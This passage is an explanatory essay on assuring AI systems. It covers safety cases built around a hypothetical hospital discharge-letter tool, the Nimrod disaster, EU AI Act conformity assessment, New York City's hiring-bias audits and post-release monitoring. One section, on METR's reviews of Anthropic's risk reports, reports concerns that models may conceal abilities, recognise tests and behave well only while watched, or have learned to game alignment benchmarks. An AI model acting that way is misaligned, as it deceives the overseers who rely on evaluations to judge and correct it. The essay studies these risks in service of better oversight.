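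Much of UL 4600 consists of lists of things to consider, at four levels from mandatory to recommended. A developer can leave out many of these items if it explains why they do not apply. The lists are useful because a team's safety argument can't cover a hazard the team never thought of. But they were written for vehicles, so a hospital would need its own list, with entries such as two patients who share a name.

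### A small case for the discharge tool

The top claim of the illustrative case is that version 4 of the tool is acceptably safe for drafting discharge summaries for adults leaving the hospital's general medical wards. Suppose the hospital, after consulting patients and family doctors, defines "acceptably safe" as no more than two letters a year going out with a severe error. Four claims support the top claim.

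| Supporting claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification covers the errors most likely to harm patients. | Review by family doctors, ward doctors, pharmacists and patients; hospital's approval | Engineering judgement and organisational decision | The group may have overlooked a hazard. |
| No more than one draft in 10,000 has a severe error. | Almost 60,000 clean drafts across two age groups | Measurement | Reviewers may miss plausible errors. |
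| No letter goes out without a doctor's approval. | Proof about the sending software; review of how it records approval | Proof and engineering judgement | Someone may use a doctor's login. |
| Doctors correct most of the severe errors in drafts. | Doctors caught 16 of 20 planted errors. | Measurement | Doctors may read less carefully in daily use. |

The claim about doctors' corrections is the weakest part of the case. At the permitted limit, the hospital would get about 7.3 drafts a year with a severe error. If doctors catch 80% of them, as they did in the test, about 1.5 such letters a year go out and the top claim holds. But the test used only 20 planted errors, so at 95% confidence the true catch rate could be as low as 60%. In that case about 2.9 letters a year would go out, and the top claim would be false. To support the top claim at the same confidence, the hospital would need the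 same 80% result on a little over 100 planted errors.

Even a larger test would measure how doctors read when they may know they are being tested. In normal work, a doctor who signs ten letters a day would encounter a severe error about once every 1,000 working days, or more than four years. Few people stay alert for something so rare, so the doctors' check may become less reliable as the tool improves. The proof doesn't address this problem, because it establishes only that a doctor approved each letter.

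The provider could rely less on the doctors by demonstrating a lower error rate, but halving the limit would double the number of drafts to check. The hospital could also start with one ward, so that fewer errors would reach patients while it collects better evidence about its doctors.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably reached a duct carrying very hot air, and that this danger had been part of the aircraft's design for decades.

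BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, but Haddon-Cave's review found it full of errors. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet presented the work as complete. Neither the ministry's project team nor QinetiQ, the company acting as independent adviser, examined it properly. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork. He thought a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

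Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in a 2011 paper that the method itself encourages this mistake. If a company asks engineers to show that a system is safe, they will look for evidence that it is, and probably find some. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Leveson would have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm. Defenders of safety cases can fairly reply that a good one requires a hazard analysis first, but the Nimrod team had done one too, and their expectation that the aircraft was safe affected how carefully they finished it.

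A case can also be persuasive about every hazard it lists but omit an important one. If nobody has thought of patients who share a name, the discharge tool's diagram will have no empty box to show that the hazard is missing. Claims about completeness, such as the one in the first row of the table, therefore deserve more suspicion than claims about a measured rate.

False precision is another danger. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four supporting claims. The chance that at least one is false could be as high as 4 × 5% = 20%, so the assessor may be only 80% sure that they are all true. This arithmetic is sound, but only the second claim has a test designed for 95% confidence. For the completeness of the hazard list, 95% would be a guess, so the final 80% would also rest partly on a guess, even though it would look like a measurement. The NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and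 Michael Holloway examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in such arguments, and reported in 2017 that the methods could give implausible results. An assessor does better to give figures only for what has been measured, and to explain the reasons for confidence in the other claims.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would begin by looking for risks. He also wanted the cases to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the system instead of outside consultants. These are sensible lessons from one detailed investigation, but nobody has shown by controlled comparison that shorter cases prevent more accidents.

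Other reformers want authors to attack their own claims. In eliminative argumentation, confidence grows only as authors find specific doubts and remove them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method similarly requires authors to look for such doubts, called defeaters, and record how they dealt with each one. A 1984 psychology experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston offers some support for this approach. Students with strong views on the death penalty judged research about it, and they were less biased when asked to consider how they would have judged the same study had it reached the opposite result. Asking them to be fair did not reduce their bias. The effect may be weaker for engineers who have a product to sell and a release date to meet.

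Evidence for assurance cases as a whole is also thin. A 2017 report for NASA by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill drew on more than 50 publications and interviews with practitioners. Most of the support they found for the claimed benefits came from experience and case studies. Controlled evidence would be hard to get, because serious accidents are rare and no company builds the same aircraft both with and without a safety case to compare the results.

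Independent review is the most common safeguard. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and was still flawed, so appointing one is not enough. The reviewer also needs time, access and the freedom to disagree, as recent reviews of an AI company's risk reports show.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument much like a safety case about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" in February to "low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

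The argument has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which addresses the possibility that hazards were missed. Anthropic also lists doubts, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and so could behave well only while being tested.

Anthropic supports its claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" with four others, each of which puts it only at "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models' alignment. Several modest findings can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they do not share a weakness. For example, a reader might start at even odds and see four findings,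 each three times as likely if the model has no hidden misalignment as they would be if it had some. If the findings are independent, the odds against misalignment rise to 81 to 1, and its probability falls to about 1.2%. If all four share a blind spot, they count as one finding, and the probability is still 25%. Models that recognise tests could create such a blind spot, because both earlier and current models might have misled Anthropic.

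METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

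An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable. Similarly, the claim that the discharge tool is safe because the hospital uses it on only one ward holds only until the hospital expands its use. To keep the same rating for much stronger models, Anthropic will need better evidence about alignment, monitoring or both.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

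Anthropic also gave METR extensive non-public data for a review of a different section, on the risk that AI automates research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But Anthropic had said that the models had not crossed its early warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up, and METR found it plausible that they already had.

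METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in its May review of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reader with only the original report would have had to take the conclusion on trust. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the review probably improved the argument.

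Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of outside auditors is premature, because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or falsify. Anthropic's eight claims are at least structured, and METR could say which parts of the argument it found weak. But there is no agreed method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and Cotra notes that training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks. The provider of the discharge tool has an easier task, because a pharmacist can compare a draft with the patient's record and count the missing medicines.

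## Deciding who checks, and what a certificate shows

The provider of the illustrative discharge tool has written its assurance case, and somebody now has to decide whether its argument is sound. This could be the provider's staff, the hospital, an audit firm that the provider pays, or a public authority. Insurers may also examine a system before they cover it.

### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | Access | Independence | Cost | Typical failure |
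|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Code, data, staff and failed tests, but seldom the inside of a bought-in model | None | Low, because the evidence is already in the building | Staff see what their employer hopes to see |
| The customer | The tool's output and its own records | High before it buys, lower once it depends on the tool | Staff time, which every customer spends again | The test is too small to reveal rare errors |
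| A paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Partial, because the client chooses and pays | Fees, and the provider's time | The auditor answers a narrow question that the client picked |
| The state, or a body it designates | Potentially the widest, with legal powers behind it | High for an authority, partial for a private body that the provider pays | Taxes or fees, and often a delay before sale | Too few experts, so the check stops at the paperwork |

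A hospital has good reason to check strictly because errors would harm its own patients, but it can rarely test enough. Suppose its doctors read all 1,400 drafts that the discharge tool produces in a week and find no severe errors. They can then say with 95% confidence only that the severe error rate is below about one in 470, which is not enough to confirm the one in 10,000 that the provider promised. The hospital's check is better suited to finding common local problems, such as a ward whose records the tool handles badly.

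An auditor faces a similar limit. Suppose the tool makes a severe error in five drafts out of 10,000, five times the promised maximum, and the provider's reviewers missed every one in their test of 60,000 drafts. If the auditor has pairs of doctors reread 600 of those drafts, the doctors will spend about 200 hours and have only a 26% chance of finding even one error. The auditor would learn more by planting known errors in the provider's test. To do that, the auditor needs access to the test while it is running, which the provider has to grant in the contract.

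State-designated bodies resemble paid auditors more than their title suggests. The notified bodies that assess products under EU law are mostly private companies, and the provider usually chooses one and pays it. The main difference is that a public authority has first examined the body's competence and impartiality. Even a competent, impartial checker can repeat a mistake in the standard it applies, as Det Norske Veritas did with the wind farm foundations.

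### When the AI Act requires an outside check

The reason a system counts as high-risk determines who carries out its conformity assessment.

Most Annex III systems need no outside assessor. For seven of the eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, the Act prescribes "internal control", according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, requires the provider to verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and to examine its technical documentation against the Act's requirements. The provider must also verify that its development process and its monitoring after release match that documentation. So a company that becomes a provider by setting up a chatbot to sift job applications will assess the system itself.

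The eighth area is biometrics, where the rules are stricter. A provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards for the Act's technical requirements, or "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt as a substitute. If neither exists, or the provider has followed only part of a standard, a notified body must assess the quality management system and the technical documentation. If the police, immigration authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

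For Annex I products such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. If the discharge tool warned of dangerous combinations of medicines, the same notified body would normally examine it under both medical device law and the AI Act. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. A manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can use that option only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements.

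Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, criticised the original version of this arrangement because, under some product laws, an assessor examines the product but not the organisation behind it. They argue that a single inspection establishes little when a system keeps learning or nobody can see how it works, so the assessor also needs to know how the organisation deals with unexpected behaviour. They also worried that the Commission's proposed amendment would let an assessor approve the organisation without examining the system. The text that the European Union adopted in July 2026 avoids both problems by requiring assessment of the technical documentation and the quality management system, with continued surveillance afterwards.

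Under certain conditions, notified bodies that already assess these products may also assess the AI in them. But they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for these products begin.

Jacobs and colleagues also identify a gap in the rules for custom-made medical devices. EU device law exempts most of them from outside assessment, even when it classes them as risky. The AI Act treats a product as high-risk only if outside assessment is compulsory, so AI in these devices is also exempt from the Act's requirements on risk management and accuracy, unless it has a use listed in Annex III.

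Jacobs and colleagues also object to internal control itself, because the provider assesses its quality management system only once. A notified body would return to check that the provider still follows the system, and could test the AI system again. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks whether outside assessors are competent, so their employer's field would grow if more providers needed an outside assessor, but their comparison of the two procedures is accurate. The Commission can extend the notified-body route to the other seven areas without a new act of Parliament, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

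### Certifying a process and certifying a system

A certificate can cover an organisation's processes or a system's performance. An assessor who certifies the quality management system of the discharge tool's provider confirms that the provider has procedures for setting error limits, testing against them and handling failures, and that its staff follow them. A provider could pass with a limit of one severe error in 50 drafts. A performance certificate might state that version 4 of the tool met a limit of one in 10,000 on a specified kind of sample. This would be more useful to the hospital when it buys the tool, but the result may no longer hold once the provider replaces the language model. The process certificate can remain valid through many such changes because it doesn't depend on how well any one version works.

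The first European standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, deals with processes. Digital Policy Alert records that the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, it specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, including how they govern, document and control their development work. The European Commission explains that a provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply, so an authority has to prove that it does not.

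The presumption of conformity for EN 18286 covers Article 17, on quality management, but not the accuracy and robustness requirements in Article 15. Following EN 18286 also does not let a biometrics provider choose internal control, because that choice depends on standards for the technical requirements. Providers of high-risk biometric systems will need an outside assessment unless those standards or common specifications arrive before the Annex III duties begin in December 2027.

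Some companies already have certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI. It helps organisations that develop or use AI to set objectives, assign responsibilities and manage risks. The Commission requested a new standard because it considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 different from those of the quality management system in the AI Act. The new standard, EN 18286, is organised around what the Act requires of a provider and its product. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 will have done some of the same work, but its certificate creates no presumption of compliance with the Act.

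The standards most relevant to performance are much further behind. Work on accuracy and robustness restarted in August 2026 as two projects. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's national standards body, gives 4 August as the start date for EN 18229-4, on accuracy, and DIN lists the same date for EN 18229-5, on robustness. That left 16 months before the Annex III duties begin. CEN and CENELEC set up their AI committee in June 2021 and took five years to publish their first standard for the Act. The new projects can draw on earlier drafts, but a provider would be unwise to count on the finished standards being ready in time. It could soon have a certified process for setting an error limit but no standard to help it decide what the limit should be.

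A certifier's accreditation can help buyers judge what its certificate shows. Jacobs and colleagues explain that a body accredited under ISO/IEC 17021-1 audits management systems, and that this accreditation alone does not qualify it to assess technical systems. ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, processes and services. Europe's association of accreditation bodies prefers this standard for the AI Act's notified-body procedure, because the assessor has to examine documents about the system as well as the organisation.

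Certifiers have begun to sell both kinds of check. BSI, Britain's national standards body, which also runs a certification business, is accredited to assess high-risk biometric systems under the AI Act and sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that BSI's October schemes cover high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management. A scheme for language-model performance is closer to what a hospital needs than a process certificate. The hospital would still have to ask which version BSI tested, what kind of records it used, and what error rate would have made the model fail.

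The rules for designing such schemes are unfinished too. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) describes a draft international guide to designing them, which was open for comment until 3 November 2026. A planned European standard, prEN 18285, would list the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements, according to VDE, a German association of electrical engineers. Until assessors share such a list, two of them could ask for different evidence about the same system and reach different conclusions.

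### New York City's compulsory bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor examine the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with that law, although the employer may have broken others.

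For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that they had published only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their use meets any of these conditions, so two of them can use the same software and only one may need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer owed one. The study calls this "null compliance".

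Employers also had a financial reason to stay silent. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published audit with a bad result could help someone bring a discrimination claim worth much more.

The audits that did appear were weak evidence. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that over 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. The law may exclude much of that software, so the gap does not measure how many companies broke the law.

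Gerchick and colleagues also found that missing data could change the results. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 30 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool advanced five of them. If all 30 were women, the tool advanced 50 of 130 women, and the ratio falls to 0.77. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for applicants like these, the tools' ratios could often fall below 0.8.

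Some news outlets had nevertheless described the law as making companies prove their software was free of bias. Readers could not easily check even the published figures over time, because some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address, erasing the previous one. The city's enforcement agency kept no public collection of the audits.

That agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, enforced the law poorly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. When they made test calls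 to the city's complaint line, 75% never reached the department. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. Some of the 17 potential problems concerned the auditors' independence. Researchers had found all 32 companies through their published audits, so the department reviewed only employers that had made some effort to comply.

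The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, expect stricter enforcement. But an employer that publishes nothing still faces little risk of enforcement unless a candidate complains.

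### Training and grading the auditors

The UK government has tried to improve AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports that the UK's AI assurance market has 524 companies, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of that market. The department thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, but this forecast is hopeful and comes from a paper meant to promote the industry.

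The government considered accrediting firms that check AI systems. However, accreditation has to rest on technical standards, and few exist, according to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. The government also judged the market too young for general rules on certifying assurance firms, according to the law firm Wiggin (2025). It decided to develop an assurance profession first. ISMS.online's *Can the UK create a multibillion pound AI assurance sector* reports that it also set aside £11 million for research into new methods.

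An AI Assurance Consortium followed in June 2026, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), by techUK, a trade association for technology companies, lists the consortium's tasks for the first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that auditors need from their clients. The map could matter most, because Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* notes that companies without clear guidance may withhold information. techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group, so the companies that auditors will examine can influence what information auditors may expect to see. Certification of individual auditors is planned for later.

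Getting access is even harder with the most advanced models, because their developers keep much of the relevant evidence secret. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the companies that build these models. The levels range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

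Such labels would let readers distinguish a brief review, like METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, from a deep one. But the levels measure how thorough the audit is, not how well the company does, so a developer could get a terrible result from the most thorough audit. A headline that mentioned only the level would mislead readers, as the early coverage of New York's law did. The levels also don't resolve Cotra's objection that auditors have no standardised claims to verify.

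### Should independent checks be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory outside audits is that the people at risk often cannot protect themselves. A hospital can refuse to buy a tool that has had no outside audit, but a job applicant has no contract with the company whose software rejects them. When audits are voluntary, companies that don't expect good results can also choose not to commission one. A second reader often finds more than the first. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in documents where the city's department had found one, although nobody has established how many were real violations.

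Opponents reply that a compulsory check is only as good as the available checkers and standards. If every high-risk system needed a notified body's assessment tomorrow, providers might wait months for an assessor who had no agreed standard for accuracy. Large companies could absorb the fees and delays more easily than a start-up with nine employees. Buyers might also trust a hurried certificate and check less themselves. These are good reasons to introduce compulsory checks gradually, but they become weaker as standards and assessors appear.

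Another objection is that auditors who depend on their clients will not be honest. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in a trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants already had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

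The trial shows that how auditors are chosen and paid can matter as much as whether audits are compulsory. It also had a legal limit and an instrument that could check the auditor's reading, which many AI audits lack. The discharge tool could have both, so a regulator could require the tool's provider to pay into a fund, and the regulator could then assign the auditor. Random assignment would help much less with claims that nobody can yet measure, such as the claim that a model has no hidden aims.

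Regulators could also keep self-assessment and inspect a random sample of systems each year. If an authority inspected 5% of them annually, a provider that sold the same product for ten years would have a

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

chance of at least one inspection. This would need far fewer assessors than checking every system before sale, and it would reach providers about whom nobody complains. The penalty for a false self-assessment would have to be large enough to worry a provider that expects to escape inspection more often than not. The authority would also need a list of the systems to sample from, which New York City never had.

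## Keeping the guarantee true after release

The assurance case for the illustrative discharge tool describes one version of the tool, used in one hospital, when it was tested. The case can stop being true without anyone making a mistake, because the hospital, its staff and the tool's suppliers keep changing things.

### Why a guarantee expires

The best-known reason a guarantee stops being true after release is a change in the system's inputs. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model because it was raising spurious alerts. In 2021 Samuel Finlayson and colleagues attributed the alerts to changes in the hospital's patients during the COVID-19 pandemic.

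Staff can also use a tool beyond its intended purpose. If the medical wards like the discharge tool, the surgical wards may start using it too. The hospital's managers would probably see this as a success, but the tool would then be writing letters about operations and wound care, which no test included.

A supplier's update can break things that customers depend on, even if the new model is better overall. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, at that time OpenAI's best model. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. Software that ran the code automatically would have failed, although a person could have fixed the code by deleting the marks.

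Finally, people may rely on a system more than its provider planned. If doctors come to trust the discharge tool and catch only half of its severe errors, instead of the 80% in the assurance case, more than three letters a year will go out with a severe error. The case's top claim allows at most two. Doctors may also lose skills that the hospital needs when the tool is off. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed.

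### Retesting after a change

Read literally, the tool's specification requires repeating the complete test, with about 20,000 hours of doctors' reading, after every change that voids its figures. A provider that adjusted its instructions every month could not repeat the test that often.

The supplier can group its changes into one or two releases a year. It can also retest only the affected part when a change cannot influence what the model writes, such as a new layout for the medicine list that ordinary software copies from the record. For a new model, it can promise less at first. About 3,000 error-free drafts in each age group, which would take 2,000 hours to read, would support a limit of one severe error in 1,000 drafts. The hospital could then decide whether to accept the weaker promise or keep the old version.

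Keeping the old version depends on the model's developer. Many developers offer a model under a dated name, which always refers to the same version, and a general name, which refers to the newest. The provider should use the dated name and record the version with every draft. Developers eventually retire dated versions, however. If the developer gave 60 days' notice, the provider would need more than 70 doctors reading full time to finish the complete test before the old version was retired, so it should negotiate a longer notice period.

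A hospital that gets the tool through its records supplier may see neither name. Besides requiring notice in its contract, it can run the same 50 old records through the tool every night and have software compare the doses and dates with earlier results. (Comparing the wording would raise constant alarms, because it varies from run to run.) If an update spoils one record in ten, the chance that the 50 include at least one of them is

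1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99%.

If an update spoils one record in 1,000, the nightly test has only about a 5% chance of detecting it. The test can therefore reveal an unannounced update with large effects, but it can't show that an update is safe.

### A monitoring plan

The hospital and the provider should agree on a monitoring plan before release, when neither is trying to excuse a failure. For every draft, the hospital should log the version of the tool, a copy of the patient's record as it was when the tool wrote the draft, the draft itself, the signed letter and the time the doctor spent on it. Without that copy of the record, a reviewer cannot tell whether a wrong dose came from the tool or from the hospital's own data. The logs contain medical information, so they need the same protection as patient records.

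Software can compare drafts with signed letters at almost no cost, but a fall in corrections could mean either that the drafts have improved or that doctors have stopped reading them closely. The hospital can find out which by planting known errors in some drafts, as long as its software stops any letter that still contains one from going out.

An illustrative plan might look like this:

| What to watch | Who reviews it | When to raise an alarm | First response |
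|---|---|---|---|
| Version behind each draft | Hospital's IT staff, daily | Any change the provider has not announced | Stop drafting until the provider explains it |
| Patients' ages, length of records, conflicting doses | Provider's engineers, monthly | The mix no longer matches the specification | Test the tool on the new mix |
| Patients for whom the tool produces no draft | Ward managers, weekly | More than 2% in either age group | Find out which records it declines |
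| Random sample of 300 drafts a month | Two doctors who did not sign the letters | 23 minor errors, or one severe error | Trace the cause |
| Planted errors, at least 100 a year | Hospital's safety officer | Doctors catch fewer than three in four | Give doctors more time, or use the tool on fewer wards |
| Reports from family doctors, pharmacists and patients | Hospital's safety officer, daily | One severe error in a letter | Warn the family doctor and search for similar letters |

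The plan should also state when the hospital will switch the tool off. If a severe error has a cause that will recur, such as a new layout for laboratory reports, the hospital should switch the tool off for the affected patients the same day. If nobody finds the cause within a week, it should switch the tool off for everyone and have doctors write the letters. One named person at the hospital needs the authority to switch the tool off without the provider's consent, because the provider loses money while it is off.

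### Why a monthly count misses rare failures

A simpler plan would be to count severe errors each month and raise an alarm when there are too many. At the permitted rate of one in 10,000, the hospital's 6,000 drafts a month would contain 0.6 severe errors on average. Suppose the hospital raises an alarm at three. If errors are independent and average λ a month, the chance of three or more is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2).

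With λ = 0.6, this gives a false alarm in about 2.3% of months, which seems acceptable. But if the error rate triples, λ is 1.8 and the alarm goes off in only about 27% of months, so the hospital would wait nearly four months for it on average.

Even these figures assume that reviewers find every severe error. At the reading speed assumed earlier, the review would take about 14 full-time doctors. If they found only 80% of the severe errors, the chance of detecting the tripled error rate would fall to about 18% a month.

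Lowering the alarm threshold to two errors would catch the tripled rate in 54% of months, but it would give a false alarm in 12%, or more than one a year. Counting errors over a year works much better. An alarm at 14 errors would catch a tripled rate 97% of the time and give a false alarm in under 2% of years. But by then the tool would have made about 22 severe errors instead of seven. A provider with twelve such hospitals could collect the same number of drafts in a month, so it should pool their results. A pooled count may still miss a fault that affects only one hospital.

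Samples are even less useful for severe errors. At the tripled rate, a sample of 300 drafts has about a 9% chance of containing even one. Samples work well for common errors. At the permitted rate of one in 20, the same sample would contain 15 minor errors on average. An alarm set at 23 minor errors would catch a doubling of that rate in about 93% of months, and would give a false alarm in about 3% of months when the rate had not changed. A rise in minor errors may also be an early sign of a rise in severe ones, if the same faults cause both.

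When failures are this rare, a statistical signal will usually come too late. The hospital should instead investigate each severe error as an accident, and watch for changes in the model, the patients and the doctors' habits that could cause more of them.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before it significantly changes a medical device, so every major retraining of a device's AI model could require one. The manufacturer can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a submission for each. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating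 and releasing them, and their likely impact.

Suppose a US version of the illustrative discharge tool warned of dangerous combinations of medicines, and the FDA regulated it as a device. Its plan might allow the provider to retrain the warning model twice a year on records from new hospitals. The plan would specify the test data, the error rates that each new version must meet and how the provider will inform hospitals. It would also cover the risks of retraining, which could, for example, cause more false warnings at the old hospitals. The provider would not release a version that failed the test. Extending the warnings to children would be a new use, so the provider would normally need a new submission.

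The main strength of such a plan is that the manufacturer chooses its test before seeing the result. But the FDA approves the method, and the manufacturer itself judges whether each version passed. The plan also has to describe the changes, so one that promised to adopt whatever language model a supplier released next would probably be too vague. Approval of the manufacturer's changes also does not address changes in the patients.

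### Recalls and reports of AI medical devices

Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues (2025) examined the 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6%. The FDA also counts corrections such as software fixes as recalls, so a recalled device may stay in use. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which is a good reason to monitor a system most closely at the start.

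Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, but that does not prove validation would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of all the devices but accounted for over 90% of the recalls. Their devices may be worse, or more hospitals may use them and notice the faults.

The other 94% of devices may not all have worked well. Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) studied the malfunction and injury reports that the FDA's main database held for about 950 AI devices, and found that nearly all the reports concerned a handful of the devices. They concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices. Its forms are better suited to a pump that breaks than to a model whose accuracy slowly declines, since no single patient's case reveals the decline. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices'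 performance in real use, including how to detect drift.

### Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make monitoring compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check whether the system still complies with the Act. The provider must base this work on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

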